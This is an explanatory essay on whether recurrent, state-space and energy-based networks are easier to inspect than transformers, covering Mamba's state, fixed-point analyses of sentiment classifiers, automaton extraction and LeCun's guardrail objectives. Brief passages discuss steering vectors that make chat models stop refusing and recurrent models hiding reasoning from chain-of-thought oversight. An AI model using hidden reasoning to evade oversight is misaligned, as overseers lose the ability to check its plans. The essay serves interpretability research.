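# Are neural networks with an explicit state easier to inspect than transformers?

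## What an explicit state is, and what it means to inspect a model

A neural network that processes a text has to carry information from earlier words to later ones. Its state is the set of numbers that it carries from one step to the next and that its later behaviour depends on. Recurrent neural networks hold this state in an object of fixed size and rewrite the object at every step. Their state is explicit because the design confines it to a defined place and specifies the rule for updating it. The transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models, instead keeps a record of every token (a word or piece of a word) that it has processed, and the record grows with the text.

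Interpretability research tries to find out how trained networks work internally. Engineers write the training procedure, but an optimisation process sets the millions or billions of weights, so knowing how a network was trained does not explain how it works. Most current methods were developed around transformers. Some researchers expect networks with an explicit state to be easier to study, because the state is a known place to look. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as a state and what counts as inspecting a model.

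### How a transformer handles a sequence

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in Pythia-160M, a small research model that serves as an example below). A stack of layers then modifies the vectors. Every layer adds its output to what was already there, so the vector at each token position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as

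h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, Attn is the attention module, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Because the contributions add up, an investigator can split the final sum into parts and see what each component contributed. In this respect transformers are already fairly convenient to study, and anyone claiming that a rival design is easier to inspect has to take this into account.

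Information passes from one position to another only through attention. Each module contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three trained matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v for that position. At position t it takes the dot product of the query with the key of every position j up to t, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

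a_{t,j} = softmax_j(q_t · k_j / √d)

output_t = Σ_{j≤t} a_{t,j} v_j

The number d is the length of the head's vectors. The output is a weighted average of the values, and another matrix maps it back into the residual stream.

In a language model, the vectors at one position never depend on later positions, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same once the model has computed them. Software therefore stores them in a key–value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Each token adds one key and one value per head in every layer, and the cache keeps all of them.

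### Recurrent networks and state-space models

A recurrent network replaces the growing record with a single update:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

At each step t, the network computes its new state from the previous state and the current input x_t, using the same trained function f every time. In the simplest versions, f multiplies each by a weight matrix, adds the results and squashes the sum into a fixed range. A network with several layers has one such state per layer. The first token of a text can affect what a layer does at the thousandth token only if its influence persists through every update in between.

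State-space models (SSMs) are recurrent layers whose update is linear in the state. The best-known one for language is Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, presented as an alternative to the transformer. A Mamba layer splits its input into channels and runs a small recurrence in each. In the notation that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, use for one channel, slightly simplified:

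h_t = A_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

The input x_t is one number, and the state h_t is a short list of numbers, 16 in the original Mamba. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so A_t sets how much of each entry in the previous state is kept. B_t sets how the input enters the state, C_t sets how the state's entries combine into the output y_t, and D sets how much of the input is added directly to the output.

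Earlier state-space models used the same coefficients at every step. In Mamba, A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the current input, so researchers call the model selective. This makes a large difference on tasks that require a network to keep some tokens and drop others. Gu and Dao trained small two-layer networks to reproduce 16 tokens scattered at random among filler in sequences of 4,096. A plain state-space layer reached 18.3% accuracy with fixed coefficients and 97.0% with input-dependent ones.

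Most of this selectivity comes from one quantity, the step size Δ_t, which the layer computes afresh for each token and channel. It enters the update twice:

A_t = exp(Δ_t A)

B_t = Δ_t × (a linear function of the layer's input)

The entries of A are negative and do not change after training. If an entry is −1 and the step size Δ_t is 0.01, the corresponding state entry keeps 99% of its value from one token to the next and 37% after a hundred such tokens. If Δ_t is 5, less than 1% survives a single token, and the new input largely replaces it. Gu and Dao start training with the 16 entries of A at −1, −2 and so on down to −16, so the same step size erases some state entries much faster than others. They also prove that in the simplest case the rule reduces to the gate of older recurrent networks, h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t, with g_t between 0 and 1. This is attractive for inspection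 because g_t, a single number per channel and token, measures how much of the previous state the layer overwrote.

The update is also convenient because the entries of the state within a channel do not mix. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) point this out in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, where they go on to rewrite the whole recurrence as a form of attention.

Besides the recurrence, a Mamba layer has a short convolution that processes the input before it reaches the state, mixing each token with the three before it, channel by channel. Information can therefore pass from one token to another by two routes, and an investigator who examines only h_t will miss one of them. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024), a study of how these models forget, estimates that the convolutions' combined reach grows by four tokens per layer, to 192 tokens in a model with 48 layers. It treats the convolution as a minor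 store of context compared with the recurrent state. That seems fair for long texts, but less obviously so for the short prompts that interpretability researchers tend to use in experiments.

Mamba also has a residual stream. Each layer takes the running sum, widens it, applies the convolution and the recurrence, multiplies the result by a gate, narrows it and adds it back to the sum. Most of the layer's parameters are in the matrices that widen and narrow the vector, and comparatively few are in the recurrence. A simple rule updates the state, but a larger, more complex network computes what enters it and processes what comes out.

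### A transformer has a state too

By the definition given above, the key–value cache is a state: the model carries it from step to step, and its later behaviour depends on it. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, make this exact. They let the state of a recurrent layer be a matrix with g(t) rows. An ordinary recurrent network has g(t) = 1. A transformer has g(t) = t, and its update rule consists of appending a row:

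(K_t, V_t) = (K_{t−1} with k_t added, V_{t−1} with v_t added)

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) also lists the cache as the recurrent state of attention. The cache has a defined location and a stated update rule, but its size is not fixed, so there is no pressure to compress. Gu and Dao write that attention "explicitly does not compress context at all", whereas a recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into the same few numbers.

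The number of values a model stores as it reads depends on the model and, for a transformer, on the length of the text. Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M are a good pair to compare because their developers trained both on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. Gu and Dao's code repository gives Mamba-130M 24 layers and a model width of 768. A configuration file on the model-hosting site Hugging Face gives 1,536 channels per layer, 16 state entries per channel and a convolution four tokens wide. The recurrent state therefore holds 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers, whatever the length of the text. The convolution also needs the last three inputs of every channel, another 110,592 numbers, which the comparison below leaves out. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 layers of width 768 for Pythia-160M. With one key and one value per layer, the model stores 12 ×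 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers for each token.

| Tokens processed | Mamba-130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 589,824 | 4,718,592 | 18,432 |
| 32 | 589,824 | 4,718,592 | 589,824 |
| 256 | 589,824 | 4,718,592 | 4,718,592 |
| 2,048 | 589,824 | 4,718,592 | 37,748,736 |

After 32 tokens, about the length of a long sentence, the transformer's cache is as large as Mamba's state. At 2,048 tokens, the length on which both models trained, it is 64 times as large. The table also includes Mamba-2, the successor model, which has 128 state entries per channel instead of 16, so its state is as large as Pythia's cache at 256 tokens. On a short prompt, the recurrent model may well have more numbers to examine than the transformer. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) makes the same point about linear attention, a close relative of the state-space layer. RWKV, another family of recurrent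 language models, is closer in state size to the original Mamba. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) equates the state of one RWKV layer with about 32 cached tokens.

The gap is much wider for larger models and longer texts. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) compares models of 1.5 billion parameters at 128,000 tokens and reports 25.77 gigabytes of cache for a transformer, about a thousand times the 26 megabytes of state for Mamba-2. The comparison also includes a hybrid, which combines recurrent layers with three attention layers and stores 3.22 gigabytes of cache and 22.75 megabytes of recurrent state. Over 99% of the memory this hybrid carries forward is key–value cache, so any advantage an explicit state has for inspection applies to less than 1% of that memory.

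Counting the numbers in a model's state can overstate how much of it the model uses. Oren and colleagues limited the caches of several transformers of about 7 billion parameters by discarding, at each step, the token with the lowest attention score. With an eighth of the full cache, the models predicted the text of whole books almost as well as before, but they needed about half the cache to answer questions about details in scientific papers. Much of the transformers' large state was evidently unnecessary for at least some tasks.

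A smaller state is not necessarily easier to interpret. Each row of a transformer's cache belongs to a known token position, although in the higher layers it also contains information from other positions. The entries of a recurrent state can't be matched to positions this way, because each is a sum over everything the layer has processed, with older contributions reduced by varying amounts.

### Recurrence in depth, energy and spikes

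The recurrence described so far runs in time, meaning the network reuses the same update from each token to the next. Recurrence in depth means applying the same layers several times to a single token before the model produces its output. The two are independent. A transformer that loops through its layers is recurrent in depth, but it still keeps a key–value cache for the earlier tokens. Mamba is recurrent in time and runs each token through its layers once. Looping in depth lengthens the computation between one written word and the next without giving the model a compact memory of the text.

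Energy-based models and spiking networks also come up in this debate. An energy-based model assigns a single number, the energy, to each combination of an input and a candidate answer, and finds its answer by adjusting the candidate until the energy is low. Each unit in a spiking network adds up incoming signals in an internal voltage and emits a brief pulse when the voltage crosses a threshold, roughly as nerve cells do.

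### Five things that "inspect" can mean

People who disagree about whether a design is easy to inspect often mean different things by "inspect". It helps to separate five meanings, because a model can be easy to inspect in one sense and hard to inspect in another.

The most modest form of inspection is reading a variable, which means finding out from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) whether, say, a sentence is in the past tense or a bracket is still open. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the variable from the activations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

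A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. Individual neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, and one leading explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions φ_i and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them,

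h ≈ Σ_i α_i φ_i

with most of the coefficients α_i at zero. A researcher then looks at the texts on which a direction is active and tries to name it. The method has recovered millions of features from large transformers, though Barez and colleagues caution that many may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

An explicit state gives such tools a definite object to work on, but the numbers in it still need interpreting. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examined Mamba models trained to memorise pairs of symbols and return the second when shown the first. The raw state had no clear meaning, but projecting it into the vocabulary space produced a table that plainly showed the stored pairs. Reading the state therefore depended on finding the right transformation, and this was on a task where the right answers were known in advance.

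To find which parts of a network matter for a result, researchers intervene on its computation, most often by activation patching. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use prompts in which three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone; the correct next word is "Lucas". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt and on a corrupted one with different names, copies one activation from the corrupted run into the original run, and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, that activation carried something the answer depended on. The state of a recurrent network is a natural place to intervene, because replacing the states of all layers between two tokens, together with the convolution buffers, replaces everything the model retains of the earlier text. Doing the same in a transformer would require replacing the whole cache.

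It is much harder to recover an algorithm, which means stating the procedure a network follows as well as where it takes place. Researchers usually describe the result as a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. A much-studied example is induction, in which a model completes a repeated pattern by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed it. In transformers, two attention heads in successive layers can do this together. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit may capture only some of the computation behind a behaviour, and that it is difficult to show that a circuit is sufficient.

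Steering means changing what a model does by altering its activations or state while it runs. A common recipe takes the average activation on examples of a wanted behaviour, subtracts the average on examples of an unwanted one, and adds a multiple of the difference during use:

v = mean(h | wanted) − mean(h | unwanted)

h_new = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers have used such vectors to make chat models refuse requests or stop refusing them. Steering is a form of control and also a test, since a direction that changes behaviour must have some causal connection with it. But one can steer a model without understanding it, because an added vector may disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Conversely, Barez and colleagues stress that even an experimentally confirmed mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over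 the behaviour it produces.

Finally, overseeing reasoning concerns the intermediate steps a model takes to reach an answer or a plan. Current language models write many of these steps out as text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A human or another model can read this text without a probe, although it may not faithfully describe the internal computation. For this purpose, the important property of an architecture is how much sequential work it can do without writing anything down, which some researchers measure as opaque serial depth. A model with a small state that is easy to probe could still be hard to oversee if it reasoned in that state instead of in text.

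Researchers who favour recurrent, energy-based or spiking designs argue that they can mathematically analyse and directly adjust a defined state with a known update rule. Others doubt that the architecture makes much difference. They can cite Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, who applied circuit-finding tools developed for transformers to Mamba and found initial evidence that the tools work well there. Still others think recurrence would make models less safe, because it could hide reasoning that transformers currently have to write out.

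## The case that recurrent networks can be read as dynamical systems

The best argument for recurrent networks is that they are dynamical systems, in which a rule repeatedly takes a state of fixed size and returns the next one. Mathematicians have studied such systems for more than a century and know how to work out where a state settles, whether it returns after a small push, and how quickly the effect of the push fades. These are properties of the update rule, so they should hold at the thousandth token as well as the tenth. Unlike probing, this approach also doesn't require an investigator to choose a concept in advance. A transformer's key–value cache is less suited to this analysis because it keeps growing and so never returns to an earlier value.

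### From an update rule to memory lengths

The analysis usually begins with fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. The best-known application to language is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They call the update function F and look for states h* that satisfy h* ≈ F(h*, 0), with a zero input standing in for a word that carries no information. To find them, they minimise

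q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units in the state. The quantity q is the average squared change that one step would make to a unit. The network's weights stay as they are, and an optimiser adjusts h until q falls below 10⁻⁸. The search starts many times over from states that the network visits while it processes real text, so that the fixed points it finds lie in the region the network uses.

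F is nonlinear, but very close to a fixed point a linear rule approximates it well. With Δh_t for the distance h_t − h*, the rule is

Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t

The matrix J_rec holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and J_inp holds the derivatives with respect to the input. An eigenvector of J_rec is a direction that the update only stretches or shrinks, and the factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue λ. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, in which case the state also rotates.) Each such direction is a mode. After k further steps, the effect of a word x on the state is a sum over all the modes:

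Σ_a λ_a^k (ℓ_a · J_inp x) r_a

Here r_a is the direction in which mode a moves the state, and ℓ_a is a matching vector, the left eigenvector, that determines how strongly the word drives the mode. A mode with |λ| below one fades, and its time constant

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

is the number of tokens after which about 37% of the effect remains. The average Yelp review in the study has about 175 words, which makes a convenient test of how much a given mode could remember from the first word to the last:

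| Eigenvalue λ | Time constant τ, in tokens | Share left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 17% |
| 0.9 | about 9.5 | about 0.000001% |

Small differences between eigenvalues near one greatly change how long a network retains information. A network that has to judge a whole review needs at least one eigenvalue extremely close to one, and the other modes can hold information only over short spans of text.

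### A line of fixed points in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify texts as favourable or unfavourable. One was the plain, or "vanilla", recurrent network. The other three (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN) have trained gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The texts were 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

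The paper analyzes the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews in detail. Its individual units looked inscrutable when the researchers plotted them over time. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a much simpler picture. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the state over 1,000 test reviews. In untrained networks, the variance was spread over many more directions.

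The search returned about 500 fixed points, which lay along a single curve aligned with the direction that the output layer reads. This is called a line attractor. The state falls onto the line quickly but hardly moves along it unless an input pushes it, so its position on the line can serve as a running tally. The network used it to count positive and negative words: words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The slowest mode pointed along the line and lasted about 1,000 tokens, the next two lasted about 100, and the rest faded faster. The other combinations of architecture and dataset gave much the same result, apart from a vanilla network on Yelp whose state oscillated.

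This analysis does more than read a variable. It explains what procedure the network follows, where the procedure takes place, and why the network still retains information from the first sentence at the end of a review. It depended on treating the state as a whole, because examining one unit at a time would have revealed little.

However, the linear description is only approximate. It predicted the next state with an error of around 10% when it used the nearest fixed point at each step. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the real one.

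A more serious reservation is that sentiment is nearly additive, so counting words almost solves the task. A bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order, reached 93.37% on Yelp, against 95.05% for the LSTM. On IMDB it reached 88.53% and beat all four recurrent networks. It therefore isn't very surprising that a network trained on sentiment counts words.

### How the networks handle "not bad"

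Word counts ignore order, so they can't explain how a network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews. The trained networks' accuracy fell by about 4%, roughly to the level of a bag-of-words model, so the networks had been using word order.

They first trained networks on an artificial language that had a few words of known value, along with an intensifier that doubled the value of the next word and a negator that reversed the values of the next four. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, as before. The intensifier pushed the state off the line for one step and the negator for four, matching the number of words each one modified.

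For the real reviews, the researchers analysed a GRU and measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp, the network's sensitivity to the word that follows. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never" and "definitely", and also from less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". These words moved the state into what was essentially a plane, with two directions accounting for 96.2% of the variance in the displaced states. The displacement faded with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. While the displacement from "not" lasted, positive words had less effect and negative words raised the tally. When the researchers removed the part of the state in this plane at every step, the network stopped handling modifiers but still added up the ordinary words.

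They then used what they had learned to improve the bag-of-words model, adding modifiers with fading effects and extra weight for words at the beginning and end of a review. Its accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, against 95.84% for the GRU. A model that a person can read therefore closed about 90% of the gap, which is a good result on a demanding test of an explanation.

The result also shows a weakness in the first analysis, whose two largest principal components didn't contain the plane that handles negation, because the state enters it only briefly. A direction that accounts for very little of the variance can still reverse the meaning of a phrase, so a compact summary of the state may leave out something important even when it captures 90% of the variance.

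### Extracting a finite automaton

For some tasks, a finite automaton provides an even simpler description. It has a limited set of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and input symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, developed a way to extract one from a recurrent network trained to accept some strings and reject others.

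Their method builds on L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on a teacher to answer whether a particular string is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must also supply a string that the automaton misclassifies. Running a trained network on a string answers the first kind of question. The second kind is hard to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check.

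The explicit state helps here because Weiss and colleagues can divide the space of possible states into regions, starting with just one, and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. An algorithm explores this automaton alongside the one L* proposes, and when they conflict, it runs the network on the strings involved. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If the rougher one was wrong, a classifier splits the region that grouped together states the network treats differently.

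The method took under two seconds to recover the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages. In 36 of 54 further experiments on randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had trained on. An older approach, which divided every dimension of the state into equal intervals in advance, ran for 1,000 seconds on some of these networks without finishing and often produced more than 60,000 states.

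The errors the method exposed are perhaps more useful than the automata. On a balanced-parentheses task, one network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network had a perfect score on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples of simple email addresses, but the method quickly showed that it also accepted "25.net". Random sampling found neither error within the same time limit. Both approaches could run the network on any string, so the difference came from using the state.

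The method is fairly limited, though, because it works only when a small automaton can describe the network. For the email network, it produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and then ran out of time. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens and gives a probability for each instead of a yes or no, so there is little reason to expect a small automaton to describe it.

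### What changes in a language model

The fixed points in the sentiment studies describe what a network does without input, but a network that processes text receives a new word at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried linearising around the average word vector instead of zero and got the same results. However, the average vector was less than 0.008 away from zero, so the two tests were nearly the same. In networks trained to imitate hidden Markov models (systems that jump at random between hidden conditions), the resting state is even less informative. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) finds a single fixed point without input, whereas random input keeps the state circulating among several clusters, and the interesting transitions occur between them.

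Different recurrent networks do not always arrive at the same fixed points. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained recurrent networks to classify what a user wants, such as adding a song to a playlist. The networks' states occupied few dimensions and, on a balanced dataset, formed a separate cluster for each intent. But the number and type of fixed points varied with the kind of recurrent cell and the network's settings. The geometry of the clusters was a better guide to what these networks did than the fixed points were.

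Predicting the next word requires a model to track far more than a tally. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) trained a recurrent language model with 130 million parameters whose working state is one vector of 2,496 numbers, alongside a matrix memory. It took 1,131 principal components to capture 90% of the vector's variance, compared with two or three for sentiment. Some things were still easy to read. The average state decoded into common function words, and the memory's 15 heads had split into six that retained information for 1 to 3 tokens and nine that retained it for 5 to 322. Wang trained only one model of each kind and didn't test whether the slow heads matter for prediction, but the difference in dimensions is so large that a plot of two or three components seems very unlikely to explain a language model.

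Mamba changes the analysis in another way. Within a layer, the update is already linear in the state, so the eigenvalues are simply the entries of A_t and nobody has to approximate anything. If the input to the recurrence is zero, every entry of the state shrinks at each step, and the only exact fixed point is a state of all zeros. A search for fixed points in the layer would therefore reveal nothing that training had put there. The useful information is in the rates of decay, and these depend on the text. Since A_t = exp(Δ_t A), the time constant at token t is

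τ_t = 1 / (Δ_t |A|)

The same entry may have a time constant of 100 tokens at one word and a fifth of a token at the next, so a Mamba layer has no fixed list of memory lengths like the one for the sentiment networks. Multiplying the factors together still gives exactly how much of an entry remains after a particular passage.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how long channels retain information in Falcon Mamba 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave the model lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. They counted a channel as long-term memory if more than 70% of its state entries kept at least 70% of their value from the first token to the end of the list. In the three layers with the most of these channels, they then set the channels' retention factors to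 zero at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, while the same intervention on randomly chosen channels had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the calculated memory lengths are relevant to recall in a large model. The method identifies which channels hold information for a long time, but not what they hold or how the model uses it.

Step sizes seem to follow the structure of a text. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, found that many layers take larger steps at the start of a sentence and where a large grammatical unit begins or ends. In the best layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, the average step size accounted for 22% of the variance in how long people spent reading each word of a set of stories. The standard predictor, how improbable each word is under the language model GPT-2, accounted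 for 21%. An investigator can read the step size at every token without training a probe, even if it only indicates how much the layer is updating.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full fixed-point analysis of a large recurrent language model. In the closest theoretical work, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) follow a text's vectors through the layers of a deep Mamba model, not the state from token to token. They prove, under simplifying assumptions such as identical decay rates in all channels, that the first token's vector attracts the others, and they observe increasing concentration on the first token in the later layers of Falcon Mamba 7B. They also describe Mamba as substantially harder to analyse than attention. Existing proofs rely on softmax making all attention weights positive, whereas the corresponding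 quantities in Mamba differ between channels and can be negative. Transformers are therefore easier to analyse for this type of question.

### The same mathematics applied to transformers

A transformer can also be treated as a dynamical system, with its layers as steps in time. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, much as an update changes a state. One objection is that every layer has its own weights, so there is no single rule to study. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

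Researchers compared the layers of trained models and found that neighbouring layers form a few groups with similar activations. They then trained a substitute for DINOv2, a widely used vision model, that runs a few blocks several times each to reproduce the activations of every original layer. Substitutes with two and three blocks reached 81.2% and 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet classification, compared with 84.5% for the original. So most of the model's computation can be rewritten as recurrence in depth, with the same few updates applied repeatedly.

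In the researchers' tests, the direction of each patch's vector stabilized in the later layers, and the vectors tended to return to their earlier path after a small disturbance. When the researchers fitted a linear rule to the changes from layer to layer, its eigenvalues lay just inside the limit for stability. Two details weaken the parallel with a recurrent network. The substitute blocks receive a signal identifying the layer they replace, so their update rule isn't quite fixed. The method also reconstructed untrained transformers even better than trained ones, which suggests that part of the regularity comes from the residual design rather than from training.

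Results for language models are less consistent. *DMDIntel* (2026), which similarly fits linear rules to hidden states, reports only decaying and stable modes for the sentences it examined. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds that transformers oscillate from layer to layer instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors, possibly because attention and MLP modules alternate. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies Weiss and colleagues' approach to automaton extraction to transformers.

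Dynamical systems tools can therefore be applied to other designs, but they suit recurrent networks better. In his survey *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) points out that a forward pass has only 6 to about 100 layers, too few to support claims about where a system eventually settles. Looped language models come closer to having a fixed rule because they reapply the same layers. Text generation runs for many steps, but its state is the whole context, which keeps growing. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that when researchers feed a model's output back to it as text, they lose the continuous state vector whose update they could differentiate directly. A network that is recurrent in time has such a vector and applies the same trained function to it thousands of times. This has allowed researchers to work out the procedures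 small networks use for simple tasks and to test them. In large recurrent language models, researchers have so far found how long memory lasts and which channels carry it.

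## The case for energy-based models

The update rule of a recurrent network turns one state into the next, but nothing in the rule measures whether the new state is better than the old one. An energy-based model includes such a measure, the energy E(x, y) of a candidate answer y to a question x. Training makes the energy low when the answer suits the question and high when it doesn't. The model starts from a poor candidate, often random noise, and repeatedly moves it downhill:

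y ← y − η∇E(x, y)

The gradient ∇E points in the direction of the change in y that would raise the energy fastest, and η sets the step size. The candidate y is the model's explicit state, and the recurrence runs in depth.

Supporters expect energy-based models to be easier to inspect and control. The energy scores the answer, so nobody has to train a separate checker. Each intermediate candidate also has an energy, so a researcher can see whether the answer improves from step to step. To make the answer meet a further requirement, a researcher can write that requirement as another energy and add it to the first.

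### What the energy measures

Fixed-point analysis is simpler when the update descends an energy E. The fixed points are the states where ∇E = 0. Near one of them, the matrix that governs the update is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and H is the matrix of second derivatives of E. Because H is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, so the state can't spiral around a fixed point as it can in a general recurrent network. If the steps are small enough and contain no added noise, the energy falls at every step until the state reaches a fixed point, so the state can't cycle endlessly either.

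Many energy-based models turn energies into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible answers. It is usually impossible to compute, but comparing two answers to the same question doesn't require it, since both have the same Z. Comparing answers to different questions is less safe. Adding any function of x alone to E changes the energies but not the answers, so the definition gives no reason to think that an energy of 3 on one question is better than 5 on another.

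A built-in score also isn't unique to energy-based models. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) points out that the negative logarithms of an ordinary language model's token probabilities sum to an energy, so a transformer can already score a finished sentence. But it normally writes the sentence one token at a time and doesn't use the score to revise it.

### Adding requirements

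Suppose a model's energy is (y − 2)², so that its preferred answer is 2, and a user would like the answer to be near 5. The user adds a penalty with weight λ:

E(y) = (y − 2)² + λ(y − 5)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives y = (2 + 5λ)/(1 + λ).

| Weight λ | Answer y | Energy from the original term | Energy from the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 5.76 | 1.44 |
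| 99 | 4.97 | 8.82 | 0.09 |

With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, descent from y = 0 covers 40% of the remaining distance to 3.5 at each step, passing through 1.4, 2.24 and 2.74. The separate columns are useful for inspection because they show which requirement was not fully met and by how much.

But the added constraint only pulls the answer closer to 5 and never holds it exactly there, however large λ becomes. A penalty with a sharp corner, λ|y − 5|, would hold the answer at exactly 5 once λ reached 6. That threshold depends on how steeply the original energy rises near 5, which is easy to work out for a parabola and very hard for a learned function with thousands of dimensions.

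Dai and Du describe how the same arithmetic can express logical combinations. If E_A is near zero for answers with property A and large for all others, and E_B does the same for B, then E_A + E_B is low only where both properties hold. The function −log(exp(−E_A) + exp(−E_B)) is low where at least one holds, and subtracting E_A from E_B favours answers with B but not A. Researchers have used such combinations to generate faces from energies trained separately on single attributes. With five attributes of four values each, this requires learning 20 conditions separately instead of having examples of all 1,024 combinations.

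The tutorial describes three difficulties with summing separately trained energies. The energies have no common scale, so the user has to choose their weights. The minimum of the sum satisfies every requirement only if the requirements are compatible. Each energy also has to be accurate near the combined minimum, where its own training data may have been sparse.

### Objective-driven AI

In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), Yann LeCun uses this way of adding costs to make a broader argument about control. He proposes a system with a world model that predicts how a sequence of actions would change the state of the world. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which he calls "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", add costs along the whole predicted path. The system then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, a method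 engineers call model predictive control.

He contrasts this with language models, which learn how to behave from examples. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that developers can fine-tune a model for common questions, but that there will always be many rare prompts they didn't cover. A guardrail term would apply to every plan, including plans for situations nobody had foreseen. His slides therefore call for systems that are controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning", and AMI Labs, the company he chairs, says its planned systems will choose actions "subject to safety guardrails".

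With this design, an investigator trying to find out why the system acted could look up the future it predicted and the cost that each term assigned to that future. A network that maps observations directly to actions keeps no such record.

The record may be difficult to read, however, because LeCun wants the search to take place in a space of learned representations instead of in language. To write a cost function for "a person gets hurt", an engineer would have to know how the world model represents an injured person, which is the same problem that probes and sparse autoencoders try to solve. The guardrail would also rely on the world model's predictions, so it would fail whenever the model wrongly predicted a safe outcome.

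Making a cost immutable also doesn't make it correct. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of LeCun's paper proposing the design, accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only after someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the module that holds the system's built-in costs. That seems right. A fixed cost can't drift during learning, but if it omits something people care about, the omission will persist too. The energy formalism gives designers a place to put the right objective, but they still have to work out what that objective is.

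### Hopfield networks and attention

The classic network with an energy function is a memory that John Hopfield described in 1982. Its state q is a list of entries that are each +1 or −1. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives its energy and update as

E(q) = −½ qᵀWq, with W = XᵀX

q ← sign(Wq)

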